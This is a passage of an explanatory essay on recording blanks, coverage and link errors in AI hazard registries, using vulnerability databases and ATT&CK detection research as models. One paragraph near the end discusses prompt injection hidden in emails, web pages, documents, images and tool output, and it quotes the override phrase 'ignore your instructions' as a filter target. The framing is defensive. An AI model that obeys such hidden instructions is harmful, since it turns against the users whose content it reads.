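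Borrowing ratings keeps the list of unknowns short, but a borrowed rating may be for a product built or configured differently. Trivy's documentation gives this as the reason it prefers vendors' ratings. For example, the NVD rated CVE-2023-0464 "high" and Red Hat rated it "low", and Trivy uses Red Hat's rating for Red Hat's software. Users can check the source of each rating in Trivy's detailed output.

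Trivy also gives each severity a number, from 0 for unknown and 1 for low up to 4 for critical. These numbers are convenient for programmers, but sorting by them puts unrated flaws at the bottom, below flaws that someone has examined and found minor. A filter for "low and above" would remove the unrated flaws altogether.

Dependency-Track, which monitors the components that software projects use, takes a more cautious approach. Dependency-Track calculates a project's risk score as

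risk score = 10 × critical + 5 × high + 3 × medium + 1 × low + 5 × unassigned

where each word stands for the number of flaws with that severity. A flaw without a severity therefore counts as much as a "high" one. Ten unrated flaws give a project 50 points, which would fall to 10 if all of them turned out to be low and rise to 100 if all were critical. This is a better default than zero, but a project with five critical flaws also scores 50. The total alone doesn't show which project needs repairs and which needs somebody to rate its flaws.

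An earlier version of Dependency-Track had trouble displaying flaws with no severity rating. Lightrun's *Vulnerabilities with Severity UNASSIGNED not Displayed Properly in UI* reproduces a user's bug report about version 3.4.1, in which one screen showed a count of 0 for a component with an unrated flaw, although another screen listed the flaw and the email alert worked correctly. Somebody who checked only the first screen would have thought the component had no flaws.

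Software can also erase a distinction that its source made. Claircore, a library for scanning software containers, translates vendors' severity ratings into a common scale. In Claircore's *Severity Mapping*, both "None" from the Linux company SUSE and "Untriaged" from Ubuntu become "Unknown". A user then can't tell the two apart, although "Untriaged" means that nobody has rated the flaw yet, while "None" might mean that somebody has rated it and found no severity.

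Missing product data is more dangerous than a missing score because the flaw may not appear in search results at all. *VulCPE* (2025) examined NVD data up to August 2024 and found at least one valid product identifier in 93.55 percent of 244,819 reviewed records. A tool that searches the NVD by product identifier will miss the remaining records, nearly 15,800 of them, without warning the user that anything is missing.

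The same thing happens when the missing information is on the user's side. If Trivy can't determine which version of a package is installed, it usually skips that package to avoid false alarms. It also skips packages that seem to come from outside the operating system's official sources. Users can choose a more comprehensive mode, which assumes the lowest version in the stated range and produces more false alarms. The documentation describes this trade-off and tells users of the default mode to consider what the scan may have missed.

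Trivy has another option that hides flaws with no patch yet. This is useful for an administrator who wants a list of updates to install. But a manager who sees only that list may think the hidden flaws don't exist. An AI registry that let readers hide hazards that have no mitigation would create the same risk.

DefectDojo, a program for tracking security findings, has the best rule of these tools for handling an unrecognized status. When it imports a vendor's advisory, it closes a finding if the vendor states that the product is not affected or is already fixed. If the vendor is still investigating, the finding stays open and unverified. A finding with an unrecognized status also stays open. DefectDojo's stated reason is that a category added in a future version of the format must not silently hide a real exposure.

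### Which records stay blank

During the NVD's disruption in 2024, the blank records were far from random, so readers could not treat the complete ones as a fair sample. Infosecurity Magazine reported on a study by the security company VulnCheck of flaws added between February 12 and May 20 of that year.

| Flaws added to the NVD in that period | Share that NIST had not analyzed |
|---|---|
| All new flaws | 93.4% |
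| Flaws with a public demonstration of an attack | 82% |
| Flaws that VulnCheck called weaponized | 55.9% |
| Flaws that attackers were known to have exploited | 50.8% (30 of 59) |

The last group comes from VulnCheck's own list, which includes CISA's KEV catalog and other exploited flaws. NIST had analyzed a much larger share of these than of the rest, so its analysts were evidently reaching many of the dangerous flaws first.

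This makes a blank harder to interpret. NIST had analyzed 835 of the 12,720 new flaws, and 29 of those, or 3.5 percent, were known to be exploited. Of the 11,885 it had not analyzed, 30 were, or about 0.25 percent. (This assumes that all 59 were among the new flaws, as the article implies.) A blank record was about fourteen times less likely than an analyzed one to describe a flaw known to be exploited. A security team that ignored the blank records would have been right about nearly all of them, but would have missed half of the flaws that attackers were known to be using.

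It is easy to mistake a missing analysis for a missing record. The article's first sentence describes the exploited flaws as missing from the NVD, although the NVD had records for them and lacked only the analysis. A reader could conclude that searching the NVD for them was pointless, when a search would have found their descriptions.

These figures are out of date now that NIST has adopted its one-day goal for flaws in the KEV catalog, which SecurityWeek's *NIST Prioritizes NVD Enrichment for CVEs in CISA KEV, Critical Software* (2026) also reports. The goal doesn't automatically cover a flaw that is only on VulnCheck's longer list.

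AI registries will have their own patterns of blanks. Editors can most easily complete records about famous products that get plenty of English-language news coverage and whose developers publish an investigation. Records of hazards that affect people with little access to journalists will tend to stay incomplete for longer. This is a guess, but an editor could test it by comparing finished and unfinished records by country, language and type of harm.

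### What a blank means in a registry of 200 hazards

An invented example shows how much a reader gains from knowing why a link is missing. A registry lists 200 hazards. At least one mitigation exists for 160 of them, and none exists for the other 40. The editors have reviewed 80 hazards and left 120 for later. When a mitigation exists, the editors find it in 90 percent of reviews. When none exists, they never list one.

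In the first case, the reviewed hazards are typical of the whole registry, so a fifth of the 80, or 16, have no mitigation and 64 have one. On average, the review finds a mitigation for 90 percent of those 64, or 57.6, and misses the other 6.4.

| | No mitigation exists | A mitigation exists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not reviewed | 24 | 96 | 120 |
| Reviewed, none found | 16 | 6.4 | 22.4 |
| Reviewed, mitigation listed | 0 | 57.6 | 57.6 |
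| All hazards | 40 | 160 | 200 |

If the registry uses a plain blank for the first two rows, it has 142.4 blanks. No mitigation exists for 40 of them, so reading a blank as "none exists" is correct only 40 / 142.4 = 28 percent of the time. A reader who read every blank that way would stop looking for mitigations for about 102 hazards that have one.

With separate labels, no defense exists for 71 percent (16 / 22.4) of the entries marked "reviewed, none found". The share for entries marked "not reviewed" is 20 percent (24 / 120), the same as for the whole registry, so this label gives no information about whether a defense exists. Separate labels give readers information that the editors already had but did not show.

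The 71 percent depends heavily on how good the review is. If the review found only 60 percent of existing mitigations, it would miss 25.6 of the 64, and "reviewed, none found" would be right only 16 / 41.6 = 38 percent of the time. If a second reviewer also finds 90 percent, and her mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's, both will miss only 0.64 existing mitigations, and the label will be right 96 percent of the time. In practice, two reviewers who search the same collections will tend to miss the same things, so the gain will be smaller. The second reviewer should therefore search different collections.

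The order of review also matters. Suppose the editors began with the 80 best-known hazards, of which only 8 have no mitigation. The review would miss the mitigations for 7.2 of the other 72, so "reviewed, none found" would be correct for 8 of 15.2 hazards, or 53 percent. Among the 120 unreviewed hazards, 32 would have no mitigation, or 27 percent instead of 20 percent. An editor can't calculate these figures for a real registry without knowing how many mitigations exist, but she can record where each reviewer searched and how she chose which hazards to review first.

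### Ready-made codes from security and medicine

Software vendors already have a small set of codes for a related purpose, which is to declare whether a known flaw affects a product. They make these declarations in VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statements, which they can publish in the format defined by OASIS's *Common Security Advisory Framework Version 2.1*, a standard for machine-readable security advisories. Red Hat's *CSAF VEX documents now generally available* lists four statuses: fixed, known affected, known not affected and under investigation.

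The set of statuses is deliberately small. In a 2021 discussion on an OASIS mailing list, a participant suggested a few mutually exclusive categories, with optional flags for further detail. This is good design because a program can act on the status even if it ignores the flags.

But VEX is a poor fit for most of the blanks in a registry. Red Hat gives the example of a flaw in three products. One has a fix, one may be out of support, and one is still waiting for an update. Customers of the last two need to know whether to wait, but none of the four statuses by itself distinguishes "we are working on it" from "we will never fix it". There is also no status for when somebody has searched for a defense without success.

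FHIR, a standard for exchanging electronic health records, has a fuller set of codes for why a piece of data is missing. It has separate codes for questions that nobody asked, questions the patient couldn't answer, and questions the patient declined to answer. Other codes cover information hidden for privacy and questions that do not apply.

| Reason for the blank | Closest VEX status | Closest FHIR code |
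|---|---|---|
| Nobody has looked | None; "under investigation" fits once work has started | not-asked |
| Someone looked and found nothing | None | asked-unknown |
| The link does not apply | Known not affected, in some cases | not-applicable |
| Someone is withholding the information | None | masked or asked-declined |
| The target catalogue has no entry | None | unsupported, approximately |

FHIR has codes that match more of the reasons, but two of the matches could mislead. "Asked-unknown" is for a patient who doesn't know the answer. An editor who has searched ten collections of mitigations knows more than that and should record it. "Unsupported" means that a computer system couldn't handle the field, not that a catalogue has the field but no suitable entry.

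VEX's "known not affected" would be a worse substitute for "does not apply". Vendors use it to reassure customers that a particular flaw does not put them at risk, but the people whom the biased sentiment model treats unfairly have no reason to feel reassured.

### Five codes and how to display them

A registry can manage with five codes, one for each reason. The wording below is a proposal that nobody has tested.

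| Code | What the reader sees | What the editor must add |
|---|---|---|
| Not reviewed | "Nobody has looked for a mitigation yet" | Nothing |
| None found | "No mitigation found in these sources as of this date" | The sources, the date and her name |
| Not applicable | "This kind of link does not apply, because..." | The reason |
| Withheld | "This organization has not released the information" | The organization, and when to ask again |
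| No entry | "This catalogue has no suitable entry" | The catalogue's version and the closest entry |

Every field should start as "not reviewed", so that an editor who does nothing makes no false claim. The other four values need an extra detail, which takes a minute or two to add and stops a busy editor from choosing "not applicable" just to clear her list. For causes, "none found" should appear as "cannot tell", since every failure has some cause.

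It would be better to keep "not reviewed" until the editor has finished than to add a sixth code for work in progress, because such labels go out of date when an editor is ill or changes jobs. The editor can also show a planned date beside "not reviewed".

**These labels shouldn't rank hazards.** Words like "low", "minor" and "lowest priority" should appear only when somebody has assessed the hazard. If the editors want to publish their review queue, they can write "We expect to review this in March", which readers won't mistake for a severity rating.

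Hazards with no severity rating should appear in their own group, so readers can see how many there are. Sorting software usually puts blanks first or last, and either position looks like a judgment about severity. Replacing blanks with a dash or a zero is no better, because a zero in a column of mitigations looks as if someone counted them and found none.

The website and the downloadable data should use the same codes. Another program that receives a code it doesn't recognize should treat the field as not reviewed, much as DefectDojo keeps an unfamiliar finding open. As with technique links, the editors should recheck "none found" and "no entry" when a source they searched publishes a new version.

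How people read blanks in practice is less certain. For *On NVD Users' Attitudes, Experiences, Hopes and Hurdles* (2024), Wunder, Corona and colleagues surveyed 71 people who use the NVD in their daily work. Respondents often mentioned missing and incorrect data. About 92 percent cross-checked information against other sources, and only about 4 percent relied on the NVD alone. These users, many of whom came from security forums and mailing lists, seem unlikely to take a blank at face value. A journalist or school administrator who consults an AI registry may have less experience, and often has no second registry to check.

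The misreadings described in this section are inferences from the labels and from how the tools behave, because the survey by Wunder and colleagues did not cover AI registries or test what people conclude from an empty field. An AI registry could test this by showing half of a group of readers a hazard with an empty mitigation field and the other half the same hazard with "Nobody has looked for a mitigation yet". It could then ask everyone whether a defense exists and what they would do next. If many people in the second group still answered that no defense exists, the editors would need better wording.

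## Measuring coverage and checking the links

Readers may trust filled fields too much, even if they have learned to distrust blank ones. Security teams have this problem with heatmaps, grids of ATT&CK techniques in which a cell is green if the team has a rule for detecting that technique. A single rule with the right label turns a cell green, even if the rule is nearly useless. The share of green cells is the team's coverage. More generally, coverage is the share of a stated set of records that has a stated kind of link or defense.

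*How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Splunk, whose software collects and searches security data. One Splunk rule raises an alert whenever somebody runs curl or wget, two common programs for downloading files. Splunk labeled the rule with the technique "Ingress Tool Transfer", in which attackers bring their own tools onto a computer they have broken into. Attackers do use curl and wget for this, but other people use them for legitimate work. The rule counts toward coverage even though Splunk evidently didn't expect much from it, giving it a confidence score of 10 out of 100 and a risk score of 1.

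Rules can also stop working without anyone noticing. Markovic (2026), in *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps*, reports that the security company Conifers assessed 14,652 detection rules in use at its customers. In the average organization, 47 percent needed attention. Some had conditions that could never be true, and others searched data that had stopped arriving, but all still appeared as "deployed" on a dashboard. The 47 percent includes duplicates and rules that raise too many false alarms, so it is not the share of rules that miss attacks. Conifers recommends AI that writes detections automatically, so it has some interest in finding that the manual approach works badly.

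### How much of ATT&CK the products covered

Virkud and colleagues studied endpoint detection, which means watching a company's computers for signs of an attack. They took the October 2022 rules of three commercial products, along with Sigma, a public rule collection with hundreds of contributors. They counted how many of the 191 techniques in version 11 of ATT&CK appeared as a label on at least one rule.

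| Ruleset | Rules | Techniques | Coverage | Coverage by rules rated high or critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% | 46% (severity) |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% | 25% (risk) |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% | 26% (risk) |
| Sigma | 2,195 | 151 | 79% | 62% (urgency) |

The last column is a better guide to what analysts will look at, since they tend to handle highly rated alerts first. Its rows aren't comparable, because the vendors rate different things. Within Splunk and Elastic, though, about half of the coverage came from rules their authors rated low or medium risk.

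Coverage was also thin in places. In each commercial product, between 10 and 13 percent of techniques had exactly one rule. Carbon Black had 142 rules for a single technique, the misuse of trusted system programs to run malicious code. A plain heatmap shows a technique with one rule in the same green as a technique with 142.

Fifty-three of the techniques, or 28 percent, had no rule in any of the three commercial products, so a company that bought all three would have covered 72 percent of the techniques. Three of the researchers read MITRE's description of each missing technique and looked for likely reasons it was missing. Some techniques had more than one.

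| Likely reason that no product had a rule | Techniques |
|---|---|
| The available detection methods work badly, often because of false alarms | 21 |
| The attack targets something other than an ordinary computer, such as a cloud server | 13 |
| Detection depends on which applications the customer uses | 9 |
| MITRE's advice on detection is too vague | 9 |
| The attacker acts on somebody else's platform | 8 |
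| The product would have to trace a chain of events | 4 |
| The attack involves hardware or firmware | 3 |
| The attack involves removable media, such as USB drives | 3 |
| The attack depends on human behavior | 1 |
| No reason found | 2 |

One of the missing techniques is gathering information about an organization, for instance from its social media pages. Software on the organization's own computers can't detect this. A vendor could mark the technique as covered only by writing a rule that doesn't work, so 100 percent coverage would be a reason to trust a product less.

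These results describe October 2022. The vendors have had four years to change their rules, and ATT&CK now has more techniques, so the percentages are not a reliable measure of the products' current coverage. The reasons are the researchers' inferences, not explanations from the vendors, and some may no longer apply. For example, MITRE replaced the detection advice on its technique pages in October 2025, so advice that was vague in 2022 may be clearer now. But the products still can't detect an attacker's visit to a social media page.

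Virkud and colleagues measured which labels the vendors had put on their rules and ran no attacks against the products. They argued that other people treat this label coverage as a measure of security. Staff at a cyber risk assessment company told them that customers took 90 percent coverage to mean "90% secure".

### One threat, several labels

For coverage to be meaningful, vendors who detect the same thing should give it the same label. Virkud and colleagues searched the rule descriptions for the names of malware, attackers and CVEs, and found 37 threats that at least two of the commercial products mentioned. For 19 of the 37, no two products shared a technique. The products agreed completely on one threat. They labeled their rules for the criminal group FIN7 with 14 techniques in total, none of which appeared in more than one product.

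The 19 cases somewhat overstate the disagreement. A group like FIN7 does many things, so two vendors may have written rules for different parts of its activity. Pairs of rules for detecting the same behavior are better evidence, though Virkud and colleagues describe only a few.

The clearest pair of rules concerns nslookup, a program for looking up internet addresses. Elastic and Splunk each had a rule that raises an alert when somebody runs nslookup with certain options, and the rules differ by one option. Elastic labeled its rule command and control, meaning that the attacker is directing the computer from outside. Splunk labeled its rule exfiltration, which means stealing data. An investigator could reach different conclusions about what an attacker wanted depending on which product she used.

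The two labels also distort both heatmaps. Elastic's nslookup rule turns one cell green, and Splunk's turns a different one green. If neither vendor had any other rule for these techniques, each would seem to have a gap where the other was covered, although the two rules catch almost the same events. A consultant might then advise a customer to buy the other product to fill the gap.

Neither vendor made an obvious mistake, since attackers can use such lookups for either purpose. Vendors also chose different but fitting labels for CVE-2021-4034, a flaw in a Linux utility that lets a user gain administrative rights. Carbon Black labeled it "Abuse Elevation Control Mechanism", and the other two vendors used "Exploitation for Privilege Escalation". Labels varied even within Carbon Black, which had two overlapping rules for the NotPetya malware but gave only one of them the label for stealing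 passwords from the operating system.

When Virkud and colleagues showed MITRE their results, one staff member suggested that this diversity could be good. The researchers agreed that experienced analysts can cope with it when a label only helps to explain an alert. They object to counting the labels and treating the total as a score, which MITRE also discourages in its guidance.

### Two ways out of eight

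A technique is a broad description, and attackers can usually carry it out in several ways. In September 2026, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense published a method for counting these ways. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) calls each distinct way an implementation. For example, one ATT&CK sub-technique is creating a scheduled task, which makes Windows run a program at a chosen time. An attacker can do this with PowerShell, the schtasks.exe command-line tool, an XML file, or a direct change to the Windows Registry. A detection rule that looks for schtasks.exe will probably miss the Registry change.

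Implementation coverage is then

implementation coverage = implementations that the rules detect / implementations known

If a technique has eight known implementations and the rules detect two, coverage is 2/8, whereas an ordinary heatmap would show the technique as covered.

The Center counted eight implementations by combining ATT&CK's examples with Atomic Red Team, a public collection of small tests that imitate attacks, and having a language model sort the material into distinct implementations. The denominator therefore includes only methods that somebody has already described, and 2/8 would become 2/9 if researchers published a ninth that the rules miss. The fraction also gives every implementation equal weight, so it understates the defense if nearly all attackers use the two implementations that the rules detect, and overstates it if they have all moved on to the other six.

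The second part of the method, detection quality, concerns the signals a rule depends on. A signal's robustness is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid. A rule that looks for a particular file name has little robustness, because an attacker can change the name with almost no effort. *Summiting The Pyramid v2.0.0*, an earlier version of the method from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, sorts signals into five levels, from short-lived values at the bottom to signals core to the technique at the top.

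Precision is how well a signal separates attacks from ordinary activity. A signal can be robust and still have poor precision. For example, creating a scheduled task leaves certain traces whether an attacker or an administrator does it. The MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense calls a technique "ambiguous" if what defenders can normally observe isn't enough to show whether the person meant harm. For such techniques, even a rule that attackers can't evade may produce so many alerts that defenders don't read them.

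The Center also released a calculator that takes rules in Sigma's format and computes all three measures. It makes the assessment easy enough to repeat, which matters for teams with thousands of rules. But it scores only how the rules are written, so a well-written rule would presumably score well even if the data it needs had stopped arriving, as happened to some of Conifers' customers. A team can find that problem only by imitating the attack and checking whether an alert appears.

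*Putting Detection Coverage to the Test*, a companion case study by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, examined 144 Sigma rules that use Windows Security logs. It concluded that ATT&CK labels alone don't show the depth or quality of coverage. Virkud and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from much older rules.

### What a heatmap is good for

Heatmaps are still worth using despite this. Feffer considers them easy to communicate and useful for seeing where a team has mapped its rules. MITRE's *Analytic Coverage Comparison* (2024) presents similar information in a table, which lists the number of rules for each technique in four public collections, including those of Sigma, Elastic and Splunk. These counts are enough to show an engineer who has no rules for a technique which collection to search first.

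The word "covered" can lead people to mistake a heatmap for a measure of safety. Few people would make that mistake if the legend read "we have at least one rule with this label". Empty cells can also mislead, because the team may have a suitable rule under another label, as with nslookup. A heatmap is a good index to a collection of rules, but the number of filled cells is a poor measure of how good those rules are.

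### Coverage figures for an AI registry

None of the measurements so far come from AI registries, so what follows is inference, and the examples are invented. An AI registry can also produce a heatmap, with hazards in place of techniques and mitigations in place of rules. Its editors will face the same temptation to inflate coverage. If funders ask what share of hazards has a mitigation, an editor can raise the figure in an afternoon by adding "staff training" to every record.

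Suppose a registry lists 400 hazards. The editors have examined 150 of them and found at least one mitigation for 90.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share examined | 150 / 400 | 37.5% |
| Coverage among examined hazards | 90 / 150 | 60% |
| Lowest possible coverage of the whole registry | 90 / 400 | 22.5% |
| Highest possible coverage of the whole registry | (90 + 250) / 400 | 85% |

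The editors could correctly report either 60 percent or 22.5 percent, so they must state the denominator. The 60 percent is a fair estimate for the whole registry only if the examined hazards are typical of the rest. If the editors began with the best-known hazards, it is probably too high. Without that assumption, the last two rows give the figure if none of the 250 unexamined hazards had a mitigation, and if all of them did. The range from 22.5 to 85 percent is very wide, but it accurately reflects what the editors know, and examining more records will narrow it.

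The denominator for coverage should exclude records to which a link does not apply. If 30 of 150 examined hazards involve no attacker, and 84 of the other 120 have a link to an attack technique, technique coverage is 84 out of 120, or 70 percent. Dividing by 150 would give 56 percent and make complete records look unfinished. This method only works if the registry has separate codes for "does not apply" and "not reviewed".

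A registry should report how many hazards have mitigations together with the evidence that those mitigations work. If 10 of the 90 hazards have a mitigation that has worked in use, 25 have one that has worked only in a test, and the other 55 have only suggestions, then 35 of the 150, or 23 percent, have a mitigation that has been shown to work. That is well under half of the headline figure. The registry could publish this in two sentences: "We have examined 150 of our 400 hazards. Of those 150, 90 have a proposed mitigation, and 35 have one that has worked in a test or in use."

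Implementation coverage applies fairly well to attacks on AI systems. Instructions hidden from the user can reach an AI assistant in an email, a web page, a shared document, a calendar invitation, an image or the output of another program. A filter tested on emails and web pages has a depth of 2/6. Robustness and precision also apply. A filter that looks for the phrase "ignore your instructions" is easy to avoid. A rule against sending anything outside the company is much harder to get around, but it also blocks legitimate messages.

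For hazards without an attacker, an editor can count situations instead. For the pharmacy chatbot, measures backed by evidence applied in three of the four combinations of language and opening hours, which gives a depth of 3/4. They applied to 44 of the 50 dangerous answers a month, or 88 percent, so counting situations understates how much of the problem they reached. The editor should use the number of dangerous answers when she has it, and still list the uncovered situation beside it.

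### When the catalogue grows

A coverage figure can fall when the list of techniques grows, even if nobody removes a defense. ATLAS had 66 techniques in September 2025 and 101 in May 2026. Suppose a company had tested defenses against 33 of the 66, giving it 50 percent coverage. If it changed nothing and none of its defenses applied to the added techniques, its coverage in May would have been 33 out of 101, or 33 percent.

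Nothing went wrong in the winter, although a manager who saw only the two percentages would think something had. The fall isn't purely an artifact, though, because people had demonstrated some of the new attacks before MITRE listed them. The company was already exposed to those attacks, so the 50 percent overstated its coverage.

Coverage can also rise when a team's defenses haven't changed. If a catalogue has 100 techniques and a team covers 50, its coverage is 50 percent. If the catalogue's editors then split one of the covered techniques into five, and the team labels its existing rule with all five, it covers 54 of 104, or 52 percent.

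Every coverage figure should therefore come with the catalogue's version. After an update, the company should publish its coverage of the old and new lists side by side, here 33 of 66 and 33 of 101. It should also report how many of the added techniques it has examined. If it has examined none of the 35, it doesn't know whether its existing defenses work against them, and the true figure could be higher than 33 percent.

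### An audit for wrong links

All of these figures assume that the links are right. An editor can test this with a random sample, in five steps.

1. Save a copy of the registry and decide which links the audit is about. Links that people made and links that software inferred need separate audits, because their error rates probably differ.
2. Number the links and have software draw a sample at random. Checking the newest links, or those that users have complained about, is useful for finding errors but can't show how common they are.
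3. Give each link to somebody who didn't make it. She reads the evidence and marks the link as correct, wrong or "cannot tell", using written definitions.
4. Have a second person check every link marked wrong and a random share of those marked correct. The CWEAgent audit of NVD labels left out the second half of this step.
5. Publish the number of links in each group and correct the wrong ones.

Suppose the sample has 200 links and 8 are wrong. The estimated error rate is 8 / 200, or 4 percent. Another sample would probably have given a slightly different number, so the editor should also publish a range. The Wilson interval is a good choice:

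range = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the error rate in the sample (0.04), *n* is the sample size (200), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. This gives (0.0496 ± 0.0288) / 1.0192, or about 2.0 to 7.7 percent. If many people repeated the audit with new samples, about 95 percent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. In a registry of 5,000 links, the estimate is 200 wrong links, with a plausible range of about 100 to 385.

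A simpler formula in many textbooks, *p* ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 1.3 to 6.7 percent. The difference is small here, but when a sample contains no errors, the simpler formula gives a range from 0 to 0, which would rule out any errors in the whole registry. The Wilson interval for no errors in 200 goes up to 1.9 percent.

Small samples give less precise estimates than people expect. Two errors in 50 links is also 4 percent, but the range is 1.1 to 13.5 percent. If next year's audit finds 5 errors in 200 links, the editor shouldn't announce an improvement, because that range, 1.1 to 5.7 percent, overlaps most of this year's.

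The average can also hide where the errors are. For example, if 160 of the 200 links lead to techniques and 40 to mitigations, and 6 of the 8 errors are among the mitigations, the error rate is about 1 percent for techniques and 15 percent for mitigations. The second figure is rough, with a range of 7 to 29 percent, because it rests on only 40 links, but the editor can still use it to decide where to draw a larger sample.

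The range accounts only for chance in which links were sampled, not for checkers' mistakes or links they couldn't decide. If they marked 10 more links as "cannot tell", the error rate in the sample is between 4 percent and 9 percent, depending on how many of those 10 are wrong.

### An audit for missing links

Nobody can directly sample links that are missing from the registry, so this audit starts from records. The editor picks a few dozen examined records at random and asks two reviewers to find every technique link those records should have. The reviewers work separately and don't see the registry's existing links. A third person then rejects any link that the evidence doesn't support.

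Suppose the first reviewer finds 60 valid links, the second finds 50, and 40 of these are the same. Together they have found 70. The overlap also allows an estimate of how many they both missed. The first reviewer found 40 of the second reviewer's 50 links, or 80 percent. If she found 80 percent of all the links there are, her 60 links imply a total of 60 / 0.8 = 75. As a formula,

estimated total = first reviewer's links × second reviewer's links / links in common

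which is 60 × 50 / 40 = 75. About five links have therefore escaped both of them. Biologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

If the registry already had 45 of the estimated 75 links, its coverage was about 60 percent. This figure is much more useful than the share of records with at least one link, which could be 100 percent in the same registry.

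The calculation assumes that the reviewers are independent, and in practice they seldom will be. Suppose the records should have 100 links. The evidence for 75 of them is in English-language reports that both reviewers read, and the evidence for the other 25 is in Japanese reports that neither reads. The first reviewer finds 60 of the 75 (80 percent) and the second finds 50 (two thirds), with about 40 in common by chance. The formula again gives 75, although the true total is 100, because it estimates only the links that could be found in the sources both reviewers read.

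The same thing happens when both reviewers start from the same software's suggestions, or when some links are so obvious that anyone would find them. In each case, the reviewers' findings overlap more than those of independent reviewers would. Because the formula divides by the overlap, the estimate comes out too low.

Some errors raise the estimate instead. Two reviewers may record the same behavior under different techniques, as the vendors did with nslookup. If this happened to 10 of the 40 shared links, the overlap would drop to 30 and the estimate would rise to 100. Wrong links also raise the estimate, because two people seldom make the same mistake. The third person should therefore match equivalent labels and reject unsupported links before anyone calculates the estimate.

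An editor can make the reviewers more independent by giving them different sources, languages or search tools, as long as they can still find some of the same links. If one reviewer looked only for techniques against chatbots and the other only for techniques against image recognition, they would find almost none of the same links and the estimate would be enormous. When the reviewers have clearly relied on the same material, publishing the result as "probably at least 75" is safer.
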